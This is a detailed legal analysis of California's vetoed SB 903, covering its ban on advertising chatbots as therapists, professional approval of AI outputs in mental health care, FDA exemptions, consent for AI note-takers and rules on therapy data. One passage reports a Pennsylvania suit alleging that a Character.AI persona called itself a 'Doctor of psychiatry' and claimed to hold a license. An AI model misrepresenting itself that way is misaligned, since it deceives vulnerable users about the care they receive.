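Many advertising claims could describe either general wellness support or treatment. "Eases your anxiety," for example, could refer to nerves before an exam or to an anxiety disorder. The bill excluded general wellness education from its definition of "psychotherapeutic communication," but the advertising ban did not use that term. A licensing board would have had to judge from the whole advertisement whether the company was offering treatment.

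The ban's main weakness was that a company could have complied by rewriting its advertising, without making its chatbot's replies any safer. The new advertising could still have helped people who would otherwise have paid for an app believing that it replaced treatment.

### A general-purpose chatbot that answers a depressed user

Suppose a user tells ChatGPT that they have felt depressed for weeks, and it suggests exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy. The advertising ban would not have applied to that answer, because the ban covered only advertising and offers of psychotherapy services. Whether ChatGPT is a companion chatbot would have mattered only if OpenAI had promoted it as therapy or if ChatGPT's own words had counted as such an offer.

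That second possibility would arise if ChatGPT told the user, "I can be your therapist." According to the Assembly privacy committee's summary, the June version covered "the companion chatbot claiming it is a therapist". The enrolled text covered "claiming the companion chatbot is a therapist", without specifying who makes the claim. The preceding sentence is about individuals, corporations and entities, so the phrase most naturally refers to claims they make. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) described the July version in the same way.

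A licensing board could still have argued that a company "otherwise" purports to offer psychotherapy when its chatbot regularly introduces itself as a therapist. The company designs the chatbot and controls what the chatbot may claim. The argument would be much weaker if the only evidence were one sentence that a user had coaxed out of the chatbot.

### A character named "Psychologist" on a role-play platform

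A character named "Psychologist", like the one CalMatters described, is very likely a companion chatbot, since role-play platforms exist to offer users continuing conversations with humanlike characters. The name is not "therapist", but psychologists provide psychotherapy, and the bill introduced its examples with "includes", so they were not a complete list.

The platform would have replied that the character is fictional and that a disclaimer tells users so. The bill had no exception for fiction or disclaimers, but the defense has some force, because a character who plays a psychologist in a murder mystery does not offer the user any services. A character that asks about the user's own depression and proposes a course of treatment comes much closer to offering them, and the ban might well have applied to it, particularly if the platform recommended the character to people looking for help.

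Pennsylvania is testing a similar question under its medical licensing law. Alston & Bird's *Your AI Therapist May Need a Lawyer* (2026) describes the state's suit against Character.AI over a character named Emilie. According to Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, Emilie allegedly called itself a "Doctor of psychiatry" and claimed to hold a Pennsylvania license. The state alleges no injury, because the false claim alone can justify enforcement. Tech Brew's *The chatbot who cried doctor* noted that such cases test the "it's just fiction" defense. The alleged claim to a license makes Pennsylvania's case stronger than one based only on a character's name.

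### A user who creates a therapist persona

A user who tells a chatbot to act as their therapist would not have violated the ban. The user is not offering services to anyone, and the company has not claimed that its chatbot is a therapist.

Publishing the persona for other people would have been riskier. The ban covered any "individual", whether or not a business or payment was involved, so a hobbyist who published a character as "a therapist for your depression" could have violated it. The platform's position is less certain because the bill did not address whether hosting such a character amounts to offering psychotherapy. The platform would have displayed the description and run the chatbot, but someone else would have made the claim. A platform that featured the character in a mental health category would have had more trouble denying that it offered psychotherapy.

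### Why people called it a ban on AI therapy

When the bill passed, the Office of Senator Steve Padilla announced that the bill would prohibit AI algorithms from "providing or advertising 'therapy'". This summary was closer to an earlier version. The April version prohibited using, advertising or offering psychotherapy services, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducted them, according to the Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development. The enrolled bill no longer contained that general prohibition.

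SB 903 restricted claims about companion chatbots and the use of AI in psychotherapy services and screening. The phrase "ban on AI therapy" is partly right about those services, since an AI system generally could not have treated patients without a professional's review and approval. But no provision restricted people's own use of chatbots.

### Would the ban have violated the First Amendment?

The ban would have restricted what companies could claim, so a company could have challenged it under the First Amendment. A Supreme Court decision from earlier in 2026 would have been important in any such case. The veto means no court will rule on the ban.

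On 31 March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Chiles v. Salazar*, a challenge to a Colorado law against conversion therapy for minors. The challenger, Kaley Chiles, is a licensed counselor who only talks with her clients. The law forbade her to try to change a young client's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed her to support a client's gender transition. Colorado argued that it was regulating treatment and that any effect on speech was incidental. By eight votes to one, the Court held that calling Chiles's words a "treatment" did not turn them into conduct, and that the law, as applied to her, regulated speech and discriminated by viewpoint.

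The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws pass. It requires the government to prove that its law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

Critics of AI regulation think the case could also be used to challenge AI laws. Before the decision, the American Enterprise Institute's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Questions About Enforcement Remain* suggested that it could guide challenges to Illinois's ban on therapeutic communication by AI. Afterwards, the technology trade group NetChoice argued in *SCOTUS to Colorado* that the ruling has implications far beyond counseling. Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin (2026), in *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope*, describe a suit filed in April by Elon Musk's company xAI, which argued that a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination regulated speech by content and viewpoint.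 Colorado repealed the disputed provisions in May.

The argument against SB 903 would be that talk therapy is speech, so a company that offers it through software is offering speech. Because the ban singled out offers of psychotherapy, it would count as regulating speech by its content, which normally triggers strict scrutiny.

Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that it is, but acknowledges that a federal court refused to dismiss Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI on First Amendment grounds. This uncertainty matters less for an advertisement, which is the company's own speech.

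California's best reply would have been that advertising receives less protection than other speech. LawAI, a research institute, explains that courts usually judge limits on commercial speech by the *Central Hudson* test, named after a Supreme Court case. The government needs a substantial interest, and its rule must directly advance that interest without being more extensive than necessary. The First Amendment does not protect inherently misleading advertisements. Tushnet, a law professor who blogs about advertising law, discusses a case in which a state's ban on businesses displaying a barber pole without a barber's license survived this test. A rule against calling an unlicensed chatbot a therapist is similar, and the state's interest in preventing harm is at least as strong.

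*Chiles* does not rule out this reply. The Court confirmed that the government may restrict fraud without automatically facing strict scrutiny. It also observed that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with a professional's qualifications without dictating a point of view. SB 903's advertising ban took no side on what a therapist should tell a client. In a concurring opinion, Justices Elena Kagan and Sonia Sotomayor wrote that a law regulating content without favoring a viewpoint would have raised a harder question.

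However, California could not have relied on licensing alone. The Court noted that the first state bill to license counselors passed in 1976, too recently to show a long tradition. The Institute for Justice (2026), which represented a therapist licensed in Virginia, reports that in June 2026 a federal district court struck down a Washington, D.C., law that barred therapists in other jurisdictions from seeing clients in the district online. That case differs from one about chatbots, which are not licensed anywhere.

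The ban would therefore probably have survived a challenge from the maker of an ordinary "AI therapist" app. Buyers cannot tell from the term "AI" whether the product can treat an illness, even if, as the maker could have argued, they can tell that no human is involved.

A company with an FDA-cleared chatbot would have had a better case, because its advertisement could have been true and a required disclosure might have protected patients as well as a ban. Utah requires disclosures and restricts advertising for mental health chatbots without banning AI therapy outright. If a board had applied the ban to a character's lines, role-play platforms would also have had a stronger claim than app makers, because fiction is not advertising and *Central Hudson*'s weaker protection for commercial speech would not obviously apply.

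## The requirement that a licensed professional review AI decisions

The review requirement covered what AI does when people are receiving or seeking care. Section 4989.83(a) of the bill limited the tasks for which providers could use AI. Section 4989.84(b) let AI do more if a licensed professional reviewed and approved what it did, and section 4989.84(e) listed a few tasks that needed no prior review.

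### The limit to support tasks

Section 4989.83(a) applied to anyone who "provides or facilitates psychotherapy services", including hospitals, clinics and therapists in private practice. The bill did not define "facilitates", but the word probably covered online platforms that match patients with therapists. Anyone covered by the section could use AI only for administrative or supplementary support, except as section 4989.84 allowed.

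The rule would also have applied to a company that sold an app for treating depression but employed no therapists, because the bill counted any service to diagnose or treat a mental health disorder as psychotherapy. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted this to be explicit. It worried that an earlier draft, which restricted only support tasks, implied that a provider could delegate psychotherapy to AI entirely.

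Neither kind of support could involve psychotherapeutic communication, so a small change to a message could make it prohibited. An AI could tell a patient that Tuesday's session had moved to Thursday, but if it also suggested trying last week's breathing exercise, it would be giving therapeutic advice.

Supplementary support included keeping records, analyzing data on a patient's progress, finding outside resources or referrals, and helping with documentation and workflow. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences observed that the bill required a licensed professional to review the data analysis but not notes. The board had suggested that the bill's author consider requiring review of all four kinds of support.

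The bill would have let a therapist file an AI's summary of a session unread, but any "diagnoses" or "treatment plans" the AI generated would have needed approval. Progress notes often end with a diagnosis or a plan for the next sessions, so many notes would have needed at least partial review. Most therapists would have found it easier to check the whole note.

SB 903 was modeled on an Illinois law of August 2025 with similar categories. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) quotes an article by Szoke, Pridgen and Held, who found that the Illinois law leaves it unclear whether session summaries, education about mental health and warnings of risk count as therapeutic communication. SB 903 resolved part of this by classing record-keeping as support and excluding general wellness education from psychotherapeutic communication. Teaching a patient to manage a particular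 disorder still counted as therapeutic, and the bill did not mention warnings of risk.

### The five acts that needed approval

Section 4989.84(b) applied when anyone used AI in connection with psychotherapy services or to conduct triage or screening. It listed five acts that AI could not do "without review and approval by a licensed professional".

The first was making therapeutic decisions. The bill did not define the term, but moving a patient from weekly to monthly sessions or ending a course of treatment would surely count. If a professional has to approve such a decision, the AI is in effect only recommending it.

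The bill also required approval for AI to interact directly with patients in psychotherapeutic communication. This rule would have covered a chatbot that a clinic gave its patients to talk to between sessions. The Board of Behavioral Sciences was concerned about how the bill would affect apps that teach skills from cognitive behavioral therapy, because they can reinforce what a therapist has taught. Its staff thought the July version left the apps' status unresolved unless they qualified as public self-help materials, and the enrolled bill did not mention them either. An app with fixed exercises and no AI would not have needed approval, but one that used AI to compose coaching for a patient's depression probably would have.

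The third item covered therapeutic recommendations, assessment results, diagnoses and treatment plans. The workable reading is that nobody could give a software-generated treatment plan to the patient or act on it until a professional had approved it. A literal ban on generating a plan without approval makes little sense, because software has to generate the plan before anyone can review it.

Detecting emotions or mental states was the broadest item. It clearly covered software that analyzes a patient's face or voice for signs of depression during a video session. It could also have covered a program that searches patients' messages for suicidal thoughts and alerts a therapist. If the alert goes only to the therapist, who reads the message before acting, that reading could serve as the review. This argument would not apply to a program that responds to the patient by itself.

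The last item was triage or screening, which the bill defined as assessing someone's concerns and symptoms to determine how urgently they need psychotherapy, and what kind and level they need. An AI that places one caller in a group class and another with a psychiatrist performs triage, while compiling a list of nearby clinics that accept the caller's insurance is only supplementary support.

Neither the definition of triage nor section 4989.84(b) was limited to health care providers. If someone asked ChatGPT whether their low mood needed treatment and it assessed their symptoms, a licensing board could have argued that OpenAI was letting AI conduct triage. That argument is weak, because the rest of the chapter concerns professional care and licensing boards would have enforced it. But the wording gave makers of general-purpose chatbots a reason to want the exemption for suggesting that a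 user see a professional.

### Who could review and approve

The bill's 18 groups of licensed professionals all worked in mental health, which left out most doctors. A physician qualified only if they devoted a substantial portion of their time to psychiatry, or if the patient reasonably believed they did. Family doctors can diagnose depression and prescribe antidepressants, and their practices routinely use depression questionnaires, but they could not have given the approval the bill required. Nurse practitioners needed a national certification in psychiatric care, and the list did not mention physician assistants.

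The reviewer also needed California credentials. The text on GovBuddy defines physicians as people authorized to practice medicine "in this state" and cites California statutes for most other groups. A company could have used cheaper reviewers outside California only if they held California licenses.

The term "licensed professional" was misleading because it included people who have no license to practice independently. Associates have finished their degrees and are working under supervision toward a license, and trainees are still students. The bill required supervision for most of them, but its entry for social work interns was only "A social work intern," with no mention of supervision.

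Including associates and trainees as reviewers made practical sense because they treat many patients in community and training clinics. If only fully licensed people could approve AI output, a trainee who used AI to draft a treatment plan would have needed a supervisor to approve each draft.

Allowing students to review AI decisions also weakened the safeguard, because a clinic could have assigned its approvals to them even though they have the least experience recognizing wrong diagnoses. Their supervisor would still have been responsible for how they used AI, but the bill did not require the supervisor to see each output. It also did not require the reviewer to have met the patient, so a provider could have employed a few people to approve recommendations all day for patients they did not know.

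### The exception for FDA-cleared tools

An AI tool could communicate therapeutically with patients without a professional's approval if the FDA had approved or cleared it "for that use" and it complied with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Clearance to track sleep, for example, would not have allowed a chatbot to treat insomnia through conversation.

The exception for cleared chatbots appeared only under the second of the five acts. A chatbot that treats anxiety also recommends exercises and responds to the patient's mood, which are the third and fourth acts. Read literally, the bill would have let a cleared chatbot talk to patients alone but required a licensed professional to approve every recommendation. A court would probably have rejected that reading because it would have made the exception nearly useless.

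The phrase "approved or cleared" also omits one of the FDA's routes to market. The FDA approves the riskiest devices after its most demanding review and clears devices that are substantially equivalent to ones already on the market. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can use a separate route, called De Novo, in which the FDA "grants" a request. EndeavorRx, a video game for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, took that route in 2020, and the first generative AI therapy device might have to do the same if no existing device is similar enough. The broader exemption that the Assembly committee deleted had covered tools "cleared, authorized, or approved" by the FDA. Without "authorized", an opponent could have argued that a De Novo device did not qualify, although the FDA reviews evidence of safety and effectiveness on that route too.

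The bill did not specify whether an app sold directly to the public could qualify by voluntarily following HIPAA's rules. HIPAA binds health care providers, insurers and companies that handle patient data for them, but it usually does not apply to such apps.

### Which products would have qualified in late 2026

The FDA had cleared several apps for mental health conditions by late 2026, but none used generative AI. On 29 September 2026, the day before Newsom's veto, Moen (2026) counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices and found no generative AI product for a mental health condition among them. The count appears in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, a tracker on the website of the app company Veisund.

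The newest cleared product was Motivista, a prescription smartphone app from Click Therapeutics. It treats the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation and social withdrawal, in adults also under a clinician's care. Kuntz (2026), in *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms*, reported that a phase 3 trial supported it. Moen dates the clearance to 30 July and counts Motivista among four psychiatric apps cleared since 2024. In 2024, the FDA cleared Rejoyn, which adults with depression use alongside antidepressants, and DaylightRx, which treats generalized anxiety disorder.

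These products would have gained little from the exception. The bill restricted only AI, and its definition of AI required a system to infer its outputs. An app that leads every patient through the same lessons arguably does not do that, so it would not have needed an exception. If part of a cleared app did use AI to deliver treatment, the exception would have covered it for the condition named in its clearance. Chatbots that compose their own replies most needed the exception, but the FDA had not cleared any for mental health. In late 2026, a clinic that wanted a generative AI chatbot to treat patients would therefore have needed a professional's approval.

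Many companies avoid FDA regulation by selling their chatbots for general wellness. Under guidance that the FDA revised in January 2026, low-risk software can claim to help with stress without being regulated as a device, but software that claims to treat an anxiety disorder does not qualify. A company that relied on the wellness policy would have had no FDA clearance to show in California.

### What the FDA has said since November 2025

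The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed generative AI for mental health on 6 November 2025. Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device center, told the panel that the agency had not authorized any generative AI devices for mental health. According to an article on Mondaq, the experts wanted the agency to distinguish devices that consumers buy for themselves from prescription devices with clinical oversight. They also asked for a clearer line between medical devices and wellness products.

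On 18 August 2026, the summer after the meeting, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for comments on how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterward. Moen overlooks this paper when writing that nothing public followed the meeting. The paper covers all of medicine and sets no rules. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that it is neither draft nor final guidance and contains 26 questions.

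According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper proposes ranking devices on two scales, one running from giving information to acting autonomously and the other measuring how much harm a wrong output could do. A chatbot that treats severely depressed people without supervision would rank high on both. The paper also suggests that devices for patients may need tighter controls than devices for clinicians because patients are less able to recognize errors, an idea that SB 903 also rested on.

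Another proposal could have undermined SB 903's exception, which would have accepted FDA clearance in place of a professional's approval. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale and rely more on monitoring afterward, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client alert *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). If the FDA began to clear chatbots on weaker evidence, the bill would have waived the professional's approval for products about which less was known.

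Comments on the FDA's discussion paper were due by 19 October, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency received hundreds (Reuter, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, 2026). It also plans guidance on the clinical evidence needed for digital mental health treatments. Moen found that guidance on a list of documents "under construction", which doesn't indicate when it will be published.

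Some devices may reach patients without clearance. In a pilot program called TEMPO, manufacturers can ask the FDA not to enforce requirements such as premarket authorization while they collect data on how their devices perform. The pilot covers behavioral health conditions such as depression. Providers use the devices under a new Medicare payment model, and the devices must work alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment. The FDA's decision not to enforce a requirement is neither approval nor clearance, so a TEMPO chatbot that treated depression would still have needed a professional's approval under SB 903.

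### What AI could do without prior review

Section 4989.84(e) protected three uses of AI from the rest of the chapter.

AI could recommend that a person discuss their need for psychotherapy with a licensed professional, but only in response to the person's "articulated expression of serious mental health concerns". The person therefore had to raise the problem. A program that inferred depression from someone's sleep data and told them to see a therapist would not have met this condition.

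AI could also give a standardized screening questionnaire, score it by the questionnaire's own rules, and send the answers and score to a licensed professional. But it could not use them to "assess, evaluate, advise, inform, or make any decision" about the person's condition or need for psychotherapy. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), interpreting the result required professional judgment.

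The remaining exemption allowed AI to schedule, confirm and cancel appointments, send reminders, and explain how to prepare for a visit, as long as it did not provide therapy or triage.

### A patient who scores 17 on the PHQ-9

Suppose a new patient at a mental health clinic completes the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire with the clinic's AI. Each of the nine answers scores from 0 to 3, and the patient's total is 17, which falls in the range for moderately severe depression (15 to 19). The table shows how the bill would have treated the AI's possible next steps.

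| What the AI does next | Prior approval needed? |
|---|---|
| Sends the answers and the score of 17 to a therapist | No |
| Books the next open intake appointment, as it would for any new patient | No |
| Sends a reminder and directions to the clinic | No |
| Tells the patient that 17 means moderately severe depression | Yes |
| Moves the patient ahead of people with lower scores | Yes |
| Recommends weekly therapy and an appointment about medication | Yes |
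| Records a diagnosis of major depressive disorder | Yes |
| Starts treating the depression through conversation | Yes, unless the FDA has cleared it for that use |

The AI may offer every patient the same appointments, but if it uses the score to decide who goes first, it is judging urgency. Showing the patient the score without an explanation is harder to classify, because the exemption allowed the AI to send the score to a professional but did not mention the patient. The number alone may tell the patient little about their condition, but a careful clinic would have waited for a professional's approval before showing it.

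It is also unclear whether the AI could have told this patient to see a therapist. If the patient had typed "I can't cope anymore", the exemption for serious concerns would have applied. If the patient had only selected answers from a list, the clinic would have had to argue that a set of high-scoring answers is an "articulated expression". The clinic could have avoided the problem by giving the same advice to everyone who completed the questionnaire.

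The ninth question, about self-harm, matters most for safety. A therapist cannot tell from a total of 17 how the patient answered it. The bill would have allowed an AI to send all the answers to a therapist's inbox, even if nobody read them for days. But if the AI responded to the ninth answer by immediately telling the patient to call a crisis line, it would have been using a response to judge urgency, which the questionnaire exemption did not allow. The exemption for recommending a professional might not have covered this either, because trained volunteers without a license often answer crisis lines.

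A licensing board would have been foolish to punish a clinic for that warning, but the clinic could not have been sure from the bill's text that the warning was allowed. The safe solution would have been to show the crisis number to every patient, whatever their answers. A clinic could also have had the AI alert an on-duty therapist to read the answers at once.

These limits might not have applied to simpler software. A program that looks up 17 in a fixed table and displays "see a therapist within a week" applies a rule that a person wrote. If it does not "infer" anything, it is not AI under the bill's definition, and the clinic could have shown patients the same recommendation without approval. Kaiser Permanente's online questionnaire may work this way, since Kaiser denies that the tool uses AI to make clinical decisions.

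### What the wording left unclear

The bill did not specify what the professional had to approve. It prohibited letting AI do the five acts "without review and approval", which could mean approval of each output or of the system as a whole. If approving the system was enough, a psychologist at the clinic could have approved a rule once, such as giving everyone who scores from 15 to 19 an appointment within a week, and let the AI apply it to thousands of patients.

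The first reading fits the text better. Section 4989.84(e) exempted certain tasks from "prior review and approval", which implies that the five acts needed approval in advance. The FDA exception also supports this reading, because a clinic that could approve an entire chatbot once would have had little need for federal clearance to avoid reviewing its messages. In his veto message, Newsom also objected to requiring direct approval of routine screening determinations, according to Nonalgorithmic.

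It is impractical for a therapist to approve every message from a chatbot that sends 40 in an evening. A clinic might instead have had a therapist approve a script or a set of exercises before the session and read the transcript afterward. A licensing board might have accepted this for a narrow exercise, but it would be harder to defend for a chatbot that composes its own replies, since the therapist would not have seen them in advance.

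The definition of psychotherapeutic communication required a "clinical or professional setting", so it was unclear whether it covered a clinic's chatbot when patients used it at home, as they often do. The phrase probably referred to the professional relationship, because otherwise a video session with a patient at home might not count either. A company with no clinic and no therapists could have argued that its app operates in neither kind of setting, but the support-only rule would still have applied if the app treated a disorder.

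The bill also did not specify how thorough a review had to be, so a professional who approved an output after two seconds might have satisfied the wording of section 4989.84(b). The bill set no minimum review time and no limit on the number of outputs one person could approve. It did not require the reviewer to speak to the patient, read the conversation behind a recommendation or record any reasons.

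Other duties would have made such a click risky. The bill required licensed professionals to use AI in a "clinically appropriate" manner. Physicians must also meet the standard of care, which the Medical Board of California describes as the skill and care that reasonably careful physicians would use in similar circumstances. That standard already applies when they use AI, and it does not always require them to see the patient in person or in real time. But a board usually examines a decision after a complaint, and patients would rarely know how long a reviewer spent on their case. The licensing boards could have set clearer requirements by regulation.

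### Do clinicians catch AI errors?

Review protects patients only if the reviewers notice the AI's mistakes. Researchers in several fields of medicine have tested whether clinicians do this by giving them wrong AI advice. The results give some reason to doubt that requiring review is enough by itself.

In the study closest to mental health care, *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier, McCoy and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients with depression, with and without machine-learning recommendations. They compared the choices with those of expert psychopharmacologists. The recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' choices. Wrong recommendations made the choices significantly worse when they came with a brief, easily understood explanation. These explanations seem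 to have made the errors harder for clinicians to reject.

Approving a chatbot's messages is more like checking drafts of replies to patients. Biro, Handley, McCurry and colleagues tested doctors on this task in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). Twenty primary care doctors answered simulated patient messages using AI drafts, and four of the 18 drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors and sent more than a third of the flawed drafts unchanged.

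Experience makes reviewers less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions, but it doesn't eliminate the problem. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every experience level classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the figure fell to about 20% for inexperienced radiologists and 45% for very experienced ones. Reading mammograms is very different from psychotherapy, but the gap between the groups is a reason to worry about letting trainees approve AI output on their own.

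A larger study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues, 2023), found a smaller effect. It gave 457 hospital clinicians short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed the cause correctly 73% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by about 11. Showing clinicians which parts of an X-ray had influenced the biased model did not significantly help. They still resisted much of the bad advice, so their review was better than no review.

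All of these studies were simulations. The participants knew that no real patient would suffer, which may have made them less careful, but they also were not under pressure from other patients waiting to be seen. Most of the AI systems were much weaker than those of 2026. Newer systems should make fewer mistakes, but reviewers may become less watchful as a result.

Whether reviewers judge a case before seeing the AI's conclusion may matter as much as their skill. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI advice. Those who had to record their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether its advice was right or wrong. For questionnaires, SB 903 would have encouraged therapists to judge first, because without approval the AI could send them only the patient's answers and the score. For diagnoses and treatment plans, the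 bill would have let therapists see the AI's conclusion first.

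## Consent, records, responsibility and enforcement

Section 4989.83(b) covered AI recording tools, such as the note-takers many therapists already use. Nobody could use AI to record or transcribe a therapy session, another psychotherapeutic communication, or triage or screening unless the provider told the patient that it would use AI and for what specific purpose, and the patient agreed. A legally authorized representative, such as a young child's parent, could receive the explanation and agree on the patient's behalf.

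The rule did not apply to an ordinary audio recorder. A therapist could also have dictated notes to AI after the patient left, because the software would then have recorded the therapist and not the session.

### What counted as consent

The bill defined consent as "a clear, explicit affirmative act" that communicates informed and voluntary agreement. Patients could agree aloud or in writing and could withdraw their consent, but the record had to document that they had agreed. A patient who was told about an AI note-taker and began the session without responding would not have consented.

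Under the text on GovBuddy, hovering over, muting, pausing or closing digital content is not consent, so a patient who closes a pop-up about AI notes during a video session has not consented by doing so. An agreement that the provider obtains by deception is not consent either.

Accepting general terms of use did not count as consent if the terms were in a "general or broad" document that described AI alongside information "unrelated to the privacy of medical information." A clinic that mentioned its AI note-taker in a form about fees and cancellations could not have relied on the patient's signature. It might have been able to if the form was entirely about medical privacy and the patient understood what they were signing. A separate line for the patient to initial would have been a sensible precaution.

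The January version of the bill required written notice and written consent on a separate form, according to *California lawmakers target AI mental health services with new bill*, a client alert from the law firm Reed Smith. By April, the bill allowed spoken consent. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences, in *Mental Health Professionals* (2026), recommended requiring written consent again, because a signed form shows that the patient knew about the AI and gives investigators a record to check. The enrolled bill did not adopt the recommendation.

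The requirement to document spoken consent only partly addressed the board's concern. The therapist would usually write that record, so if a patient later denied agreeing, the board might have had only the therapist's word. But spoken consent has practical advantages, especially for phone screening and for patients who have trouble reading forms.

### What needed consent and what did not

The bill's consent section required consent to record or transcribe triage or screening, and subdivision (c) repeated that wording. The official digest, a summary printed at the top of the bill, misleadingly describes the rule as a ban on using AI "to triage or screen a person" without consent. A clinic probably would not have needed consent for an AI to score a questionnaire without recording a conversation, although a patient could have argued that saving their answers counted as recording the screening.

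Two of the bill's sponsors, the state associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists, also described a broader rule. In a letter that appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Mental health professionals* (2026), they wrote that patients would have to consent when a professional used AI for administrative or supplementary support. The Board of Behavioral Sciences had found an earlier draft unclear on this point. Its staff concluded that the July version required consent only for recording and transcribing, and the enrolled text supports that reading. Under it, a therapist could have used AI to bill an insurer or track a patient's progress without the patient's consent.

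The California Board of Behavioral Sciences had received a few complaints about AI in therapy over the previous year. One came from a person whose therapist had used AI to write notes after the person refused to allow it. SB 903's consent rule would have prohibited this only if the AI had recorded or transcribed the session. The refusal would have made no difference under the bill if the therapist had typed the main points and asked AI to turn them into a note.

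Another complaint was about a therapist who used AI during a session to guide interactions with a client. The consent rule would have applied if the AI transcribed the conversation, but not if the therapist typed questions into a chatbot between the client's remarks. Even then, the therapist would have had to review any therapeutic recommendations.

### A clinic with an AI note-taker

Suppose a clinic buys an AI note-taker that records sessions and drafts progress notes. The clinic meets the bill's requirements if the therapist explains at a patient's first appointment that the AI tool will record their conversation and draft a note for the therapist to correct, the patient says, "That's fine," and the therapist writes this in the record before switching on the tool.

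The therapist could not safely have switched on the tool first and used the recording as proof of consent, because the AI would already have been recording when the patient agreed.

A year later, the software company adds a feature that rates patients' moods from their voices. The tool now has a purpose that the therapist never explained, so the clinic would probably have had to tell patients about it and ask for their consent again. A licensed professional would also have had to review and approve the ratings, because detecting emotions was one of the five acts that needed approval.

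The bill did not specify who had to consent when several patients shared a session. In group therapy, the AI tool would record everyone, so the safest reading is that everyone had to agree. Under that reading, one person's refusal would have kept the tool off for the whole group.

If a patient withdrew consent partway through treatment, the therapist would have had to stop recording. But the bill did not require the clinic to delete earlier recordings, and it set no limit on how long the clinic could keep them. The patient would have had to rely on other laws to have them deleted.

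Under section 4989.83(c), a patient who refused consent did "not surrender any of their rights to care." This wording preserved the patient's existing rights but did not clearly create a new one. A health plan that owed its members treatment could not have withheld it because they refused AI recording. But a therapist in private practice, who can usually choose which clients to accept, might have argued that a new client had no right to the therapist's care. The bill could have prevented this argument by forbidding providers to turn patients away for refusing consent.

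### Selling therapy data and training models on it

Section 4989.85 required any use of AI in psychotherapy records to comply with the Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, the state's medical privacy law. It also prohibited companies and other entities from sharing, selling or storing psychotherapy data, or training models on it, "in a manner inconsistent with any applicable law."

That last phrase made the prohibition largely redundant, because anything inconsistent with an applicable law is already illegal. The April version, which did not include the phrase, prohibited companies from sharing, storing or training models on "any data obtained from psychotherapy," according to the Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development's *Mental health professionals* (2026). Taken literally, this would have stopped a records company from keeping a clinic's notes.

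TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the ban on training could halt the development of better tools and was hard to reconcile with state and federal privacy laws, which already regulate how companies use health data. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Mental health professionals* (2026) confirms that the ban was still unqualified when the bill reached the Senate floor in May. The June version added the qualifying phrase.

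The Medical Board of California's *Mental Health Professionals* (2026) leaves out the phrase in its analysis of the July version and describes a flat ban, so its readers will think the bill protected therapy data more strongly than it did.

The April version would have prohibited the company behind the clinic's note-taker from training its next model on recorded sessions, even if every patient had agreed. Under the enrolled bill, whether it could do so depended on existing law. The medical privacy law generally forbids health care providers and certain software businesses to use medical information for anything unnecessary to a patient's care unless the patient authorizes it. The company could therefore have asked patients for permission. It might also have trained on transcripts with identifying details removed, because medical privacy laws mainly protect information that can be traced to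 a person. But therapy transcripts are hard to anonymize, since a patient's account of a divorce or a crime may identify them without a name.

The section would still have given licensing boards a new power to treat a privacy violation as a violation of the new chapter, including when the violator was an unlicensed software company.

The section might also have extended the medical privacy law to companies that claim to fall outside it. It required any use of AI in "client records for psychotherapy services" to comply with that law, and if an app treated depression, its conversation logs could have counted as such records. But a court could have read the requirement as a reminder to companies and clinicians the law already covered.

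The Board of Behavioral Sciences had also received a complaint about a therapist who accidentally pasted a client's identifying information into an AI tool. SB 903's prohibition on sharing data named only a "company or entity," so it would not clearly have applied to an individual therapist. If the information came from the client's record, the bill's requirement to follow the medical privacy law could have applied. The mistake may already violate that law, in which case SB 903 would have given the board a second ground for discipline.

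### Who was responsible for a violation

Section 4989.84(c) and (d) divided responsibility between clinicians and the organizations they work for. Licensed professionals had to ensure that they and anyone they supervised used AI in a clinically appropriate way and complied with the chapter. An employer or contracting entity that "required or authorized" a tool had to deploy it lawfully and direct its clinicians to use it lawfully.

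Boards also could not discipline clinicians under the chapter for a violation that resulted solely from a part of a tool they could not control, if their employer or contracting entity had "expressly or effectively required" them to use the tool. For example, an employer might effectively require a tool by making it the only way to enter notes.

| How the therapist came to use the tool | Therapist's responsibility | Employer's responsibility |
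|---|---|---|
| Chose it without the employer's authorization | Appropriate and lawful use | None under section 4989.84(d) |
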